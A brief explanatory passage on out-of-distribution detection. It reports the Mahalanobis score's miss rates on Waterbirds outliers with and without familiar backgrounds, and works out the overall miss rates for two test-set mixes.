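Using the Mahalanobis score on Waterbirds, Ming and colleagues missed 69.35% of outliers with familiar backgrounds and 0.80% of the other outliers. At those rates, the detector would miss about 8% of all outliers in a test set where a tenth of them had familiar backgrounds, and about 62% where nine-tenths did.
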